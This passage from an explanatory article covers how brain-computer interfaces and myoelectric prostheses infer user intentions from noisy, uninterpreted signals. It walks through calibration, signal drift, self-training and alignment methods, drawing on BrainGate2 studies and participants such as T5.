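# Learning what a person wants from noisy, indirect signals: brain-computer interfaces, prosthetics and the shared code between human and machine

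## Two unknowns: what a person wants and how the person signals it

A powered prosthetic arm moves in response to signals from its wearer's body, usually the electrical activity of muscles that remain after an amputation. A brain-computer interface (BCI) takes signals from the brain and converts them almost immediately into useful output, such as cursor movement or a letter on a screen. The computer scientist Jacques Vidal coined the term in 1973, according to *Brain-computer interface* (2026), a review for clinicians by Jain, Raveendran and colleagues. In both kinds of device, as in robots that respond to gestures and keyboards that respond to eye movements, the signals have no fixed meaning and differ from person to person, so engineers cannot specify in advance what each signal means.

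*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), by Xie, Langford and colleagues, opens with the case of a prosthetic arm and a new wearer. When the wearer tenses a muscle, the electrodes record a burst of voltage, which might mean "close the hand" or "turn the wrist". A program could learn to read the burst from a record of earlier bursts and what the wearer wanted each time. But compiling that record requires finding out what the wearer wanted, and so far the bursts are the only evidence of that. Someone who knew that the wearer was reaching for a cup could work out what the bursts meant, and vice versa, but the arm's software starts without either piece of information.

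Designers of ordinary controls avoid this circle by fixing the meanings themselves. *The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) gives the example of a remote control, where the button marked 1 always selects channel 1. Nobody can write such a rule by hand for speech, gestures or brain signals, so engineers tell the user what to intend, record the signal that follows, and train a program on these pairs of intention and signal. Grizou says these recording sessions are often tedious.

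A person's *code* is the mapping from what they mean to the signal they produce. A *decoder* is a program that runs this code backwards to estimate what the person meant from a recorded signal. *Calibration* means fitting a decoder to one person using examples whose meaning is known. It has to be repeated from time to time because the relation between intention and signal drifts.

*Self-Calibrating BCIs* (Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2025) uses brain recordings from 29 people, who each kept a target face in mind while other faces appeared at half-second intervals. The brain's response to each face carries some information about how far that face is from the target. To learn how responses correspond to distances, a program needs the distances, but it can't compute them without the target face, which it is supposed to find.

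### What the sensors measure

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is cheap, portable and good at tracking fast changes, but it can locate activity only to within a few centimetres, and eye and body movements contaminate the recording. The activity of interest in a single recording is also usually several orders of magnitude weaker than the background noise, according to *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series*.

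Laboratory researchers get round this by repeating the event and averaging. *Brain responses vary in duration* (2025) describes the classic case, in which people watch a stream of frequent stimuli with a rare target among them. After averaging over several trials, the responses to the two kinds of stimulus visibly differ at around 350 milliseconds. This feature is the P300, a positive wave named for its approximate delay. If the noise is independent from trial to trial, averaging over *n* trials shrinks it by a factor of √*n*, so a hundred repetitions leave a tenth of it. This is impractical outside the laboratory, because a person reaching for a cup can't be asked to repeat the movement a hundred times first.

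Implanted electrodes record from much closer to the neurons. Surgeons can lay a strip of electrodes on the surface of the brain to pick up the combined activity of about 500,000 neurons, or insert microelectrodes into the tissue to detect the firing of a single neuron. Jain and colleagues put the signal-to-noise ratio at roughly a hundred times that of scalp EEG. But one of the most widely used implants has only 96 microelectrodes, so any estimate of what the person intends relies on a small, noisy sample of neurons. The activity of those neurons also changes with the task and the person's mental state, according to *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*.

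Electromyography (EMG), the recording of muscle activity, controls many powered prostheses. When a muscle contracts, its fibres produce small electrical potentials, and an electrode on the skin picks up their sum. *Comparative Evaluation of Myography Techniques for Prosthetic Hand Control* puts this signal between a few microvolts and about 10 millivolts. The hardware amplifies it, and a microprocessor translates it into a movement, such as opening a hand or bending an elbow. Factors other than intention also affect the signal. *Upper limb prostheses*, a review of hand, wrist and elbow devices, lists sweat, muscle fatigue, the fit of the socket and small shifts of the electrodes. The same intended movement also produces a different pattern when the wearer holds the arm in a different position.

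Two further methods measure changes in the blood. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow to active regions of the brain by detecting how haemoglobin's magnetic properties change when it gives up oxygen. It locates activity better than EEG does, but the response peaks only 3 to 6 seconds after the neurons fire, and the scanner fills a room. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which is portable, shines near-infrared light into the head and estimates the blood's oxygen level from the light that scatters back. The light reaches only the outer few centimetres, and the blood response is just as slow. *Individualized brain-computer interface for people with disabilities* judges fMRI unsuitable for many real-time uses and fNIRS more practical, though less spatially detailed.

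A camera or a motion sensor is enough to record gaze and gestures, and much of the noise in these signals comes from the person. People hesitate, make the same gesture in different ways, or try several commands to see which one works. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) expect this noise to grow when an interface is hard to understand, because confused users give more erratic commands.

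### Commands and reactions

A *command signal* specifies what a machine should do, while a *feedback signal* carries the person's reaction to what the machine has just done. *Affective Aspects of Perceived Loss of Control* describes a similar distinction among BCIs. In an active BCI, the user deliberately changes their brain activity, for instance by imagining a hand movement. In a reactive BCI, the user attends to one of several stimuli. Both produce commands. A passive BCI monitors the user's mental state while they do something else, and it can pick up reactions they didn't intend to send.

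The best-studied reaction of this sort is the error-related potential (ErrP), an EEG response to an event the person perceives as an error. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes its typical shape after a mistake in a choice task as a negative peak at about 80 milliseconds, followed by a larger positive wave between 200 and 500 milliseconds. The response is involuntary and can follow the person's own mistake or a robot's.

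*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that combined a command signal with a feedback signal. Seven people controlled a robot arm with hand gestures of their own choosing. The robot could move left, right or forward, and its program started with no information about which gesture meant which movement. After each movement, the program checked the person's EEG for an error potential and scored the movement 0 if there was one and 1 if there wasn't. The robot learned the correct mapping by adjusting its choices according to these scores.

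The program had to learn the code for the gestures, but the code for the reactions was known from the start. Kim and colleagues had already trained the error detector on recordings of people watching preprogrammed robot movements, 11 per cent of which were wrong. If the detector had worked backwards, counting errors as successes, the program would have learned to do what the person did not ask for.

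A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, in this example which way to move after each gesture. A *reward* is a number that measures how good an action was. In most reinforcement learning, where a program improves its policy by trial and error, the program receives the reward directly. With a person, the true measure of success is whether the movement was the one the person wanted. This is a *latent reward*, which exists for the person but which the machine never observes. The machine instead receives a stretch of EEG, which a *reward decoder* turns into an estimate of the latent reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) follows the same plan as Kim and colleagues, with a pre-trained decoder that turns error potentials into probabilities for a robot to learn from. Its stated motive is that button presses and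 preference labels interrupt and tire people. Other reactions might serve too. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) presents evidence that fNIRS recordings from the front of the brain carry information about how well a program is performing.

A single reading can be wrong. Kim and colleagues detected error potentials with a balanced accuracy of 90 per cent, which is the average of the success rates on wrong and on correct movements. A detector that never reported an error would be right 89 per cent of the time on their training recordings, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50 per cent. Their result is at the high end. In a review of work on human-robot collaboration, Achanccaray and colleagues found average accuracies between 54 and 87.2 per cent, though the lowest figure comes from a test with two participants. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, in *Interactive Learning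 from Unlabeled Instructions*, put the usual figure at around 80 per cent, after 30 to 40 minutes of calibration.

Repeating a question compensates for some of an 80 per cent detector's errors. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over three readings is right about 90 per cent of the time, and over five readings about 94 per cent. More data reduces the effect of noise but does not resolve the circularity described at the start, as a toy case without any noise can show.

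### The lamp

A person wants a lamp on, or wants it off, and does not say which. A machine can switch it either way. After each action the person answers with one of two sounds, A or B. One of the sounds means yes and the other means no, and the machine has no information about which is which. There are two possible goals and two possible codes, hence four readings of the situation, and each predicts what the machine will hear:

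| Reading | Sound after switching on | Sound after switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Wants it on, A means yes | A | B |
| Wants it off, A means no | A | B |
| Wants it on, A means no | B | A |
| Wants it off, A means yes | B | A |

Suppose the machine switches the lamp on and hears A. This rules out the last two readings. The first two remain, and both predict the same sound whatever the machine does next, so flipping the switch more times won't help it choose between them.

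A line of arithmetic shows where the information goes missing. Let *g* be +1 if the person wants the lamp on and −1 if off. Let *a* be +1 when the machine switches it on and −1 when it switches it off. Let *c* be +1 if A means yes and −1 if A means no. Finally, let *s* be +1 for sound A and −1 for sound B. The answer is yes exactly when *a* and *g* have the same sign, so

*s* = *a* × *g* × *c*.

The machine observes *s* and *a*, and from them it can compute the product *g* × *c*, but never *g* or *c* alone, because changing the sign of both leaves every sound unchanged. Noise doesn't change this. If the microphone records one sound in five wrongly, the two remaining combinations of *g* and *c* still give the same probability to any sequence of sounds, so by Bayes' rule the evidence multiplies the odds between them by exactly 1. A machine that starts with odds of nine to one that the person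 wants light, and even odds on the code, will still be at nine to one after a year of listening.

The two interpretations lead to opposite behaviour, and a machine that settles on the wrong one gets no warning. Suppose the person wants the lamp on and uses sound A for yes and sound B for no, but the machine has inferred that the person wants the lamp off and that the sounds have the opposite meanings. When it switches the lamp off, the person protests with B. The machine takes this as approval and keeps the lamp off, and each further protest makes it appear more successful. Xie and colleagues point to the same hazard in general terms, since a decoder that reads every reaction as its opposite makes the estimated reward rise as the real reward falls.

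The same record of switches and sounds can fit both a right reading and a wrong one, so choosing between them requires information from outside the record. This could come from a calibration trial, in which an experimenter tells the person to pretend to want the lamp on. It could also come from background knowledge, for example that people seldom say A for no, or that people sitting in the dark with a book usually want light. Both sources involve assumptions that can be false, and methods for learning from uninterpreted signals differ mainly in which assumption they use.

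An action that is right under every possible goal, or wrong under every one, can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. In their work on unlabelled instructions, Grizou and colleagues describe a simulated robot in a small T-shaped corridor, whose user wants it to reach one end of the crossbar. The user judges every move with a signal that the robot's program cannot yet interpret. If the robot only moves left and right along the crossbar, two opposite interpretations of the signals are equally valid, as with the lamp. But moving up the stem is correct and moving down it is incorrect whichever end the user has in mind, so the program can learn from those moves which signals mean "correct" and which mean "incorrect". It can then interpret the signals that follow moves along the crossbar and work out which end the user wants. The lamp allows no such action, because each of its two actions is right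 under one goal and wrong under the other.

### Four kinds of learning

What makes the lamp hard is how little the machine receives. Three better-known kinds of machine learning start with more.

| Kind of learning | What the learner receives | In the lamp example |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | The right action for each situation | A note that reads "on" |
| Contextual bandit | The reward of the action it took | A score of 1 after switching the lamp on |
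| Inverse reinforcement learning | The behaviour of an expert | The person walks over and switches the lamp on |
| Interaction with uninterpreted feedback | A signal of unknown meaning | Sound A after switching the lamp on |

In supervised learning, the learner receives the correct action for each situation. Xie and colleagues picture this as a grid with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Every cell is filled in, with 1 for the right action and 0 for the others. For a prosthetic arm, this means somebody has labelled each burst of muscle activity with the movement the wearer intended. Calibration provides these labels, but only if someone can tell the wearer which movement to intend.

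A contextual bandit observes the situation (the "context"), picks an action and finds out how good that action was. It gets no information about the alternatives, so it has to try them. Kim and colleagues' robot learned this way, with the gesture as the context. The method works even with no information about what the gestures mean, but it needs a reward that the program can read. In that experiment, the pre-trained error detector supplied the reward.

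In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner is not given a reward function, so it watches an expert and looks for one that would explain the expert's choices. Kim and colleagues mention demonstrations in which a person guides the robot by hand or steers it from a distance. The learner has to be able to recognise what the expert did. If a person gets up and turns on a lamp, the learner can see the action and reasonably infer that the person wanted the lamp on. A sound or a brain wave has to be decoded before it can serve as a demonstration, and many people use assistive devices because they cannot carry out the action themselves.

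When feedback is uninterpreted, the cells of the grid are empty, and the learner has only a signal alongside the action it chose. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, where a contextual bandit would receive the number 0 or 1 as its reward, the learner receives a picture of that digit, which it has not been taught to read. Reddy and colleagues compare the problem to first contact with an extraterrestrial who wants something from us. We would not know what task it had in mind or understand its comments on our attempts, and we could not ask it to perform known tasks to give us labelled examples. A prosthetic arm with a new wearer faces a milder version of this problem, since its designers know something about people and what they use arms for. Xie and colleagues named this fourth setting interaction-grounded learning, and their proof that a learner can succeed in it rests on assumptions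 about how the feedback arises and how often random actions turn out right.

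## Calibrating a decoder and keeping it calibrated as signals drift

In the lamp example's notation, an experimenter's instruction fixes *g*, so each signal that follows gives information about *c*. This supervised calibration works as long as the person follows the instruction and the code stays the same. But codes drift, and once people use a device for their own purposes, no instruction fixes *g*.

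### From instructed targets to a moving cursor

In *Virtual typing by people with tetraplegia using a self-calibrating intracortical brain-computer interface* (2015), Jarosiewicz, Sarma and colleagues worked with four people whose arms and legs were paralysed by a stroke or by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nerve cells that control movement. All four were taking part in BrainGate2, a clinical trial of brain implants. Each had one or two arrays of 96 microelectrodes in the hand and arm area of the motor cortex.

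Every session began with a calibration task. The computer moved a cursor to one target after another while the person imagined controlling it. Researchers call this stage open-loop because the person's brain activity does not yet affect the cursor. The software labeled the activity recorded at each moment with an arrow from the cursor to the target, and a regression on these pairs produced a first decoder. The person then used this decoder to steer the cursor to more instructed targets. The software fitted the decoder again to this closed-loop data, recorded while the person could see the cursor's errors and react to them.

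The regression uses firing rates, which the software extracts from the raw voltages. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, counted how often the voltage on each electrode dipped below a threshold, a sign that a nearby neuron had fired. They counted in 20-millisecond bins, so two arrays supplied 192 firing rates fifty times a second.

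A neuron in the motor cortex typically fires fastest when the person intends to move in one particular direction, its *preferred direction*, and more slowly as the intended direction turns away from it. The standard model is a cosine:

firing rate = *b* + *m* × cos(*θ* − *p*)

Here *θ* is the intended direction, *p* the preferred direction, *b* the baseline rate and *m* the depth of modulation. A unit is whatever one electrode picks up. If a unit has a baseline of 20 spikes a second, a modulation depth of 10 and a preferred direction to the right, it fires at 30 spikes a second when the person intends to move right, 10 for left, and 20 for up or down. Because its rate is the same for up and down, the decoder needs many units with different preferred directions.

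Jarosiewicz and colleagues used a Kalman filter, a decoder that combines the current firing rates with its own previous estimate. It assumes two noisy linear relations:

intended velocity now = *A* × intended velocity a moment ago + noise

firing rates above baseline = *H* × intended velocity now + noise

The matrix *A* captures the fact that intentions change little within a few hundredths of a second. *H* has one row per unit, with two numbers for the unit's response to horizontal and vertical velocity. Calibration estimates both matrices and the size of the noise from the labelled pairs. In use, the filter predicts the velocity from its last estimate, works out which firing rates that prediction implies, and corrects the prediction according to the discrepancy:

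new estimate = prediction + *K* × (recorded rates − *H* × prediction)

The gain *K* is small when the firing rates are very noisy, which makes the cursor smooth but slow to respond. Suppose there is one unit and one dimension, and the unit adds 2 spikes a second for each centimetre a second. If the filter predicts 4 centimetres a second, the predicted firing rate is 8 spikes a second above baseline. If the electrode records 12 above baseline and *K* is 0.25, the estimate rises by 0.25 × (12 − 8) = 1, to 5 centimetres a second. In most sessions, a separate classifier ran alongside the filter to detect when the person meant to click.

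### The assumption that people aim straight

Researchers cannot observe the movement a paralysed person intends, so they assume it points from the cursor to the target. They make the same assumption with monkeys, even though they can record the monkeys' arm movements. *A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design* (Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2012) introduced the best-known method based on this assumption, the ReFIT Kalman filter.

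*Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* describes the rule for a close variant of ReFIT. The rule assumes that the monkey always intends to move straight to the target, even while its arm follows a curve, and to stop once it gets there. The software therefore rotates every recorded velocity to point at the target, sets the velocities inside the target to zero, and fits the decoder to the altered data. ReFIT makes these changes to cursor movements that an earlier decoder produced under brain control, so it treats any detour as the decoder's error.

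When Gilja and colleagues published their result, Stanford Bio-X, an institute at their university, reported that ReFIT doubled the performance of existing algorithms. *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates achieves high-velocity prosthetic finger movements* reports that retraining on assumed intentions also improved a neural-network decoder for finger movements by 35 per cent, in two animals over three days. The benefit varies with the task. *Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT Kalman Filter* found much better stopping but a smaller overall gain than in arm studies, and notes that the reason for the improvement is not fully understood.

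Laboratories still use this method. In *Functional electrical stimulation and brain-machine interfaces*, a monkey reached at least 375 targets per session by hand while the researchers recorded its brain activity and its finger and wrist movements. They fitted an ordinary Kalman filter to these recordings, let the monkey use it for control, and then used a ReFIT filter as the final decoder.

The assumption supplies a label for every 20 milliseconds of recording, but some labels are wrong. A person might pause to read something, steer around an icon, or aim left because the cursor keeps pulling right. Jarosiewicz and colleagues suggest that a model of how the person expects the cursor to behave could improve the estimate of where they are aiming.

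### Calibrating muscle signals

Calibration for EMG follows the same plan, usually with a set of gestures in place of arrows and a classifier in place of the Kalman filter. *MyoGestic* describes a system for people who have lost the use of a hand through damage to the nervous system and often struggle even to imagine moving it. On the screen, one hand performs a movement for the person to attempt, and another shows the movement the software decodes from a bracelet of 32 electrodes.

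Calibrating the Myo armband, a consumer device released in 2014 and now discontinued, took only one repetition of each of five gestures. *Big data in myoelectric control* reports that many researchers found its gesture recognition poor, and that this gave newcomers a bad impression of EMG control in general.

Telling a person which movement to make also leaves its timing uncertain. In *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, Kaifosh and Reardon (2025) trained decoders at Meta on EMG recordings from people following on-screen prompts. Each prompt specified a gesture, but people reacted at different speeds and did not always comply, so the software had to estimate afterwards when each gesture had happened.

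### Why the signals drift

*Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* (Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes drift from noise by how long each lasts. Noise changes the decoder's accuracy from one instant to the next and averages out. Drift changes the relation between signal and intention for seconds or longer, so a decoder that was right on average no longer is.

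Signals can drift because the array shifts slightly in the tissue, its materials degrade, or the surrounding tissue reacts to it. They can also drift because neurons change their responses, or because the person learns or adopts a new mental strategy. Jarosiewicz and colleagues give reasons to expect signals to be less stable in people than in laboratory monkeys. The human brain has more room to move inside the skull, and the wires from the human arrays are 13 centimetres long instead of 3, so they pick up more interference. The researchers also recorded in participants' homes, where there were distractions and electrical noise.

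In a muscle-controlled prosthesis, sweat, fatigue, socket fit and arm position also change the signals, and even taking a sensor off and putting it back on changes them a lot. When Kaifosh and Reardon compared recordings of the same gesture from different people and different placements of their wristband, many differed as much as recordings of two different gestures.

For a cursor, the two main kinds of drift are changes in baseline and changes in preferred direction. The unit in the earlier example fires at 20 spikes a second at rest and 30 when the person wants to go right. If its baseline rises to 25, the decoder treats its resting rate as half of a full push to the right, and the cursor slides that way. If its preferred direction changes from right to up, it fires at 30 when the person wants to go up, but the decoder still counts this as evidence for right.

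Software can correct a baseline shift without labels by subtracting each unit's recent average, but this works less well while the person is steering. Someone whose cursor slides right will push left to hold it in place, and that effort enters the average, so the correction never fully removes the shift. Jarosiewicz and colleagues instead measured the slide from the cursor's decoded velocities. They subtracted a running average of those velocities, counting only fast movements to exclude the slow ones people make against the slide. A change in preferred direction is harder to correct because an average doesn't show which way the person was trying to go.

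### How fast accuracy falls

Signals can drift enough within hours to impair a decoder. Jarosiewicz and colleagues switched off all their corrections for one session with each of two participants, and typing speed fell significantly within one to two hours. One participant, T7, soon could not type at all. Restoring only the baseline corrections let him type again, and the old decoder then worked as well as a freshly fitted one. Shifting baselines therefore caused most of his decline over that hour or two.

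Preferred directions change over days. Wilson and colleagues analysed 73 sessions over five years with T5, a BrainGate2 participant in his sixties with a spinal cord injury. They fitted a linear decoder to each session and tested it on the others. Within a session, the decoder accounted for a median of 39 per cent of the variance in the assumed intention (*R*²). After one to two weeks, this fell to 21 per cent. Two decoders fitted in the same session differed by 41 degrees, partly because of noise, while decoders fitted one to two weeks apart differed by 71 degrees. A difference of 90 degrees would mean they were unrelated. Over the same period, uncorrected baseline shifts produced a typical sideways pull 0.79 times as strong as the participant's strongest deliberate push.

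Wilson and colleagues simulated this drift by assuming that the overlap between the old code and the current one shrinks by the same proportion every day. Their fit for T5 gave a daily loss of about 9 per cent. At that rate, the overlap falls to about 52 per cent after a week and below half a per cent after 60 days.

Real drift is less regular. Pun and colleagues followed two people who kept using their decoders without updates. T11 used a recurrent neural network, which takes recent history into account. Its typical error in direction was 27 degrees during the first three months and 88 degrees in the following weeks, close to the 90 degrees that random movement would average. T5 used a simpler linear decoder, whose error rose from 40 to 59 degrees within a month. Accuracy also recovered briefly for both people, in T5's case on day 28, so signals can drift back towards an earlier state.

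Some structure in brain activity lasts much longer. In *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024) recorded two people imagining the same reaching movements over 1,106 and 871 days. They compressed the activity of many units into a few dimensions and found that the resulting patterns stayed stable once they had aligned one day with another. They aligned the days using canonical correlation analysis, which needs matching trials from both days, as *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* points out. The researchers could match trials because they had set the task, but when a person is writing an email, nobody knows which trials match.

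### Learning from guesses

A device in everyday use can label its own data. The old decoder is usually roughly right, so its output can serve as the labels for fitting the next decoder, after some correction based on knowledge of the task. Machine-learning researchers call these estimated labels *pseudo-labels* and the procedure *self-training*.

A simplified example shows when this repairs a decoder and when it makes the decoder worse. A person can aim up, down, left or right, and there is no noise. The code has drifted so that the decoder's output is 30 degrees clockwise of the intended direction. The software labels each output with the nearest of the four directions, which it treats as the intended one. When the person aims up, the nearest direction is still up, so the label is correct. The same is true for the other three directions, so refitting removes the whole error.

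If the code has drifted by 60 degrees, an attempt to move up comes out closer to right than to up, so the software labels it "right". Every label is now off by one direction, and refitting the decoder to these labels increases the error from 60 degrees to 90. The new decoder looks perfect because all its outputs fall exactly on one of the four directions. Refitting fails this way only when the code drifts more than 45 degrees between repairs, so six drifts of 10 degrees, each repaired on the day it happens, leave no error even though the code has moved 60 degrees in total.

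As with the lamp, several readings of the signals fit the data equally well. We use the old decoder to choose among them, assuming the code has changed little since the last recalibration. The methods that follow differ in what other information about the task they use, which determines how much drift they can handle.

### Targets inferred from selections

Someone who clicks on a letter was probably heading for it in the preceding seconds. Jarosiewicz and colleagues used this idea, which they call retrospective target inference, to recalibrate decoders while people typed whatever they liked. After each selection, the software labelled the last five seconds as if the person had been told to aim for the selected key. It discarded moments when the cursor was moving away from the key or was already very close to it.

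The researchers compared the resulting decoders with ordinary calibrated ones in 19 sessions with all four participants. People typed an average of 12.0 correct characters a minute with inferred targets and 11.4 with instructed ones, a difference well within chance variation. One participant, a woman with ALS known as T6, then typed freely in six sessions over 42 days. She did the standard calibration only once, at the start, and her typing speed did not drop. The series ended when the click decoder, which this method did not recalibrate, became unreliable.

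To test the limits of the method, researchers simulated 80 neurons, randomly changed the preferred directions of some or all of them, and let the software recalibrate. With a quarter or half of the neurons altered, control recovered in all 20 runs. With three quarters altered, it recovered in 17. With all of them altered, it usually failed to recover because the cursor never reached a target, so the software had nothing to learn from. In two of those runs, the cursor reached a few targets by luck. These gave the software some correct labels, which improved the decoder enough to reach more targets, and control was perfect within four rounds.

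### A model of where the person is heading

Waiting for clicks wastes information, since a cursor that moves steadily towards a corner suggests a target there before the person clicks. Wilson and colleagues use a hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of hidden states from noisy observations. The hidden state is the person's target, which can be any cell of a 20-by-20 grid on the screen, and the observations are the cursor's position and direction.

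The model assumes that all cells are equally likely to be the target at the start. From one 20-millisecond step to the next, it assumes the target stays the same with probability 0.999 and otherwise jumps to any other cell. It also assumes that the cursor tends to move towards the target, but that its direction varies more close to the target, where a small displacement changes the angle a lot. A standard algorithm then finds the most probable sequence of targets. The software labels each step with the direction from the cursor to the inferred target and refits the decoder, giving more weight to labels that are more probable under the model.

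Many weak observations add up quickly. Suppose the target is on the left or right of the screen, and each step of the cursor is 1.2 times as likely if the target is on the right. If the steps are independent, the odds after half a second, or 25 steps, are 1.2²⁵, about 95 to 1 in favor of the right. If the decoder had left and right reversed, the evidence would accumulate just as fast for the wrong side.

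The tests on T5's old recordings fit this reasoning. Wilson and colleagues used the model to update a decoder from one session for use in a later one. On pairs of sessions where simple baseline correction still worked tolerably, the model typically reached about 90 per cent of the performance of full recalibration. The model and the rival methods all failed completely when the code had rotated by more than roughly 90 degrees, the point past which an old decoder moves the cursor away from the target more than towards it.

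Recalibrating every day keeps each rotation small. The researchers simulated two months of drift, matched to T5's, and measured how long the simulated user took to reach a target on day 60:

| Recalibration method | Seconds per target on day 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.57 |
| Hidden Markov model, once, from the day-0 decoder | 7.91 |
| Targets inferred from selections, daily | 1.78 |
| Hidden Markov model, daily | 1.50 |
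| Instructed targets | 1.54 |

With daily updates, both ways of inferring targets did about as well as supervised calibration. The simulated drift was unusually even from day to day because the researchers had in mind future implants with many more electrodes. A sudden large shift would be a harder test.

The person helps to keep the labels right. In another simulation, which started from decoders at least 70 degrees off, inferring targets while the user was steering drove the error far below its starting point. On recordings with similar errors it had failed. Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference to visual feedback: a user who sees the cursor going astray corrects it and usually reaches the target in the end, so the path says more about the target than the decoder's first attempt did. Recordings contain no such corrections to the old decoder's errors. (People can also change their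 own brain signals to suit a decoder, which is a matter for the later discussion of co-adaptation.)

T5 used the method live for a month without supervised retraining, and it outperformed both a fixed decoder with baseline correction and a method that aligns neural activity. Its advantage was largest when his signals differed most from those of the first day. The researchers also tested it on recordings of T11 writing emails, browsing the web and reading e-books on a home computer. It generally needed less data than inference from selections, and with more data it came closer to a supervised decoder but did not match it. Weighting labels by the model's certainty had helped with T5 but made the results worse for T11.

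### Aligning the activity itself

Another family of methods works without using the person's targets. It is based on the assumption that the brain produces the same patterns of activity from day to day and only what the electrodes pick up changes. If software can transform today's recordings to resemble those from the calibration day, the original decoder should work on them.

Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020) developed a widely used version in *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*. It summarises the activity of all the electrodes by a few underlying factors, identifies electrodes whose relation to those factors has changed little, and finds the rotation that best lines these electrodes up with the reference day. Wilson and colleagues describe the experiments as a five-day test in monkeys. The method restored good control without information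 about what the animal intended, and could outperform supervised recalibration.

Such methods treat each moment of activity as an independent sample. Karpowicz, Ali and colleagues (2025) address this weakness in *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics*. Their system, NoMAD, uses a recurrent neural network to model how activity changes over time and includes this in the alignment. According to Wilson and colleagues, the NoMAD study also showed that two earlier methods, including the one by Degenhart and colleagues, did poorly on recordings of monkeys reaching outwards from a central point.

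The likely reason is again that more than one interpretation fits the same data. If a person moves the cursor equally often in all directions, the neural activity forms a ring when plotted in two dimensions. After drift it forms another ring, which matches the first at any rotation, so comparing them can't show which point on today's ring means "up". Electrodes that have stayed stable resolve the ambiguity, but drift leaves fewer and fewer of them.

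Aligning each day with the day before keeps each correction small, but errors accumulate. If each estimate of the rotation is off by a random 5 degrees, the total error after 60 days is typically 5 × √60, or about 39 degrees. In the two-month simulation by Wilson and colleagues, daily alignment was much better than a single alignment to the first day, but users took twice as long to reach a target as with supervised recalibration, and in some sessions they had no control at all. More data did not remove errors from earlier days, because the method only compares neural activity with other neural activity. Inferring targets removes them because each new label is tied to a place on the screen.

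The two approaches can be combined. On pairs of T5's sessions where simple baseline correction still worked tolerably, averaging the outputs of the aligned decoder and the decoder trained on inferred targets gave a median of 96 per cent of supervised performance, more than either decoder achieved alone.

### Text corrected by a language model

An implant that produces text can use the statistics of language. Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, worked with T5 again, on a decoder that turned his attempts at handwriting into letters. A neural network estimated the probability of each character, and language models used those probabilities to choose the most plausible sentence. After each sentence, the software treated the corrected text as the label and retrained the network on it, mixing in older examples to keep the network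 from forgetting what it had learned. Retraining took about 9 seconds, and T5 took about 36 seconds to write a sentence.

T5 used the system in 15 sessions over 403 days. With recalibration, an average of 6.2 per cent of the words in the final text were wrong, compared with 26.5 per cent in blocks that used the original decoder. After a break, about ten sentences were enough to recover most of the lost accuracy. When Fan and colleagues reanalysed the recordings, the word error rate fell to 3.7 per cent with corrected text as the label and 2.1 per cent with the true text. The alignment method of Degenhart and colleagues hardly helped. Its error rate was 23.0 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent without recalibration. Fan and colleagues suggest that handwriting involves more dimensions of neural activity than moving a cursor, which would make alignment harder.

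They also removed the language model, so the network trained on its own uncorrected output. It got 19.2 per cent of characters wrong, compared with 4.8 per cent when the language model corrected the labels. Both networks trained on the same brain activity, so the difference came from the labels. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the true text and used it as labels, the retrained decoder's errors rose almost in proportion to the errors in the labels. The decoder's errors rose much more slowly when the corrupted text was first passed through a language model. Training too long on imperfect labels also made the decoder worse, because the network began to fit the mistakes.

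Language is a stronger guide than a grid of equally likely targets because it is less symmetrical. A cursor task looks much the same when rotated by 90 degrees, but if a decoder swaps the letters *e* and *q*, the output stops being English, so a language model can identify the error even when the intended text is unknown. The method therefore assumes that people write probable sentences. T5 was copying sentences from a standard collection of English prose. But if someone writes an unusual surname, the language model might replace it with a common word, and the decoder would then train on the replacement.

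### Recalibration outside the laboratory

*Home Use of a Percutaneous Wireless Intracortical Brain-Computer Interface* (Simeral, Hosman and colleagues, 2021) reported on people with tetraplegia using a wireless implant at home, where nobody is standing by to notice that a decoder has become worse. Pun and colleagues propose a way to detect this from brain activity alone. Their software compares the distribution of activity in the last minute with a reference from a time when control was good. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. When they added the decoder's output to the comparison, the score tracked errors in direction closely for participant T11 (a correlation of 0.93) and less closely for T5 (0.72). The score can prompt a recalibration but can't supply the labels for one. The neural part of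 the comparison would also miss a change that rotated a perfect ring of activity onto itself.

Cursor implants are closer than speech implants to recalibrating themselves at home. Inferred targets have worked on recordings of real computer use, though the hidden Markov method has not yet been tried live in that setting. Speech is harder because the decoder has to identify separate sounds or words, but the only training label is the whole prompted sentence. That label doesn't show which moment of brain activity belongs to which sound, and a person who cannot speak makes no audible sound to align the recording with. Correction by a language model could in principle work for speech, and Fan and colleagues name it as a next step.

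The human evidence also comes from very few people. T5 alone provided the five years of drift measurements, the month of live use with the hidden Markov model and the 403 days of handwriting. Wilson and colleagues say his signals may be unusually unstable, and cite an analysis of monkey recordings in which fixed decoders kept working for hundreds of days.

### Decoders trained on many people

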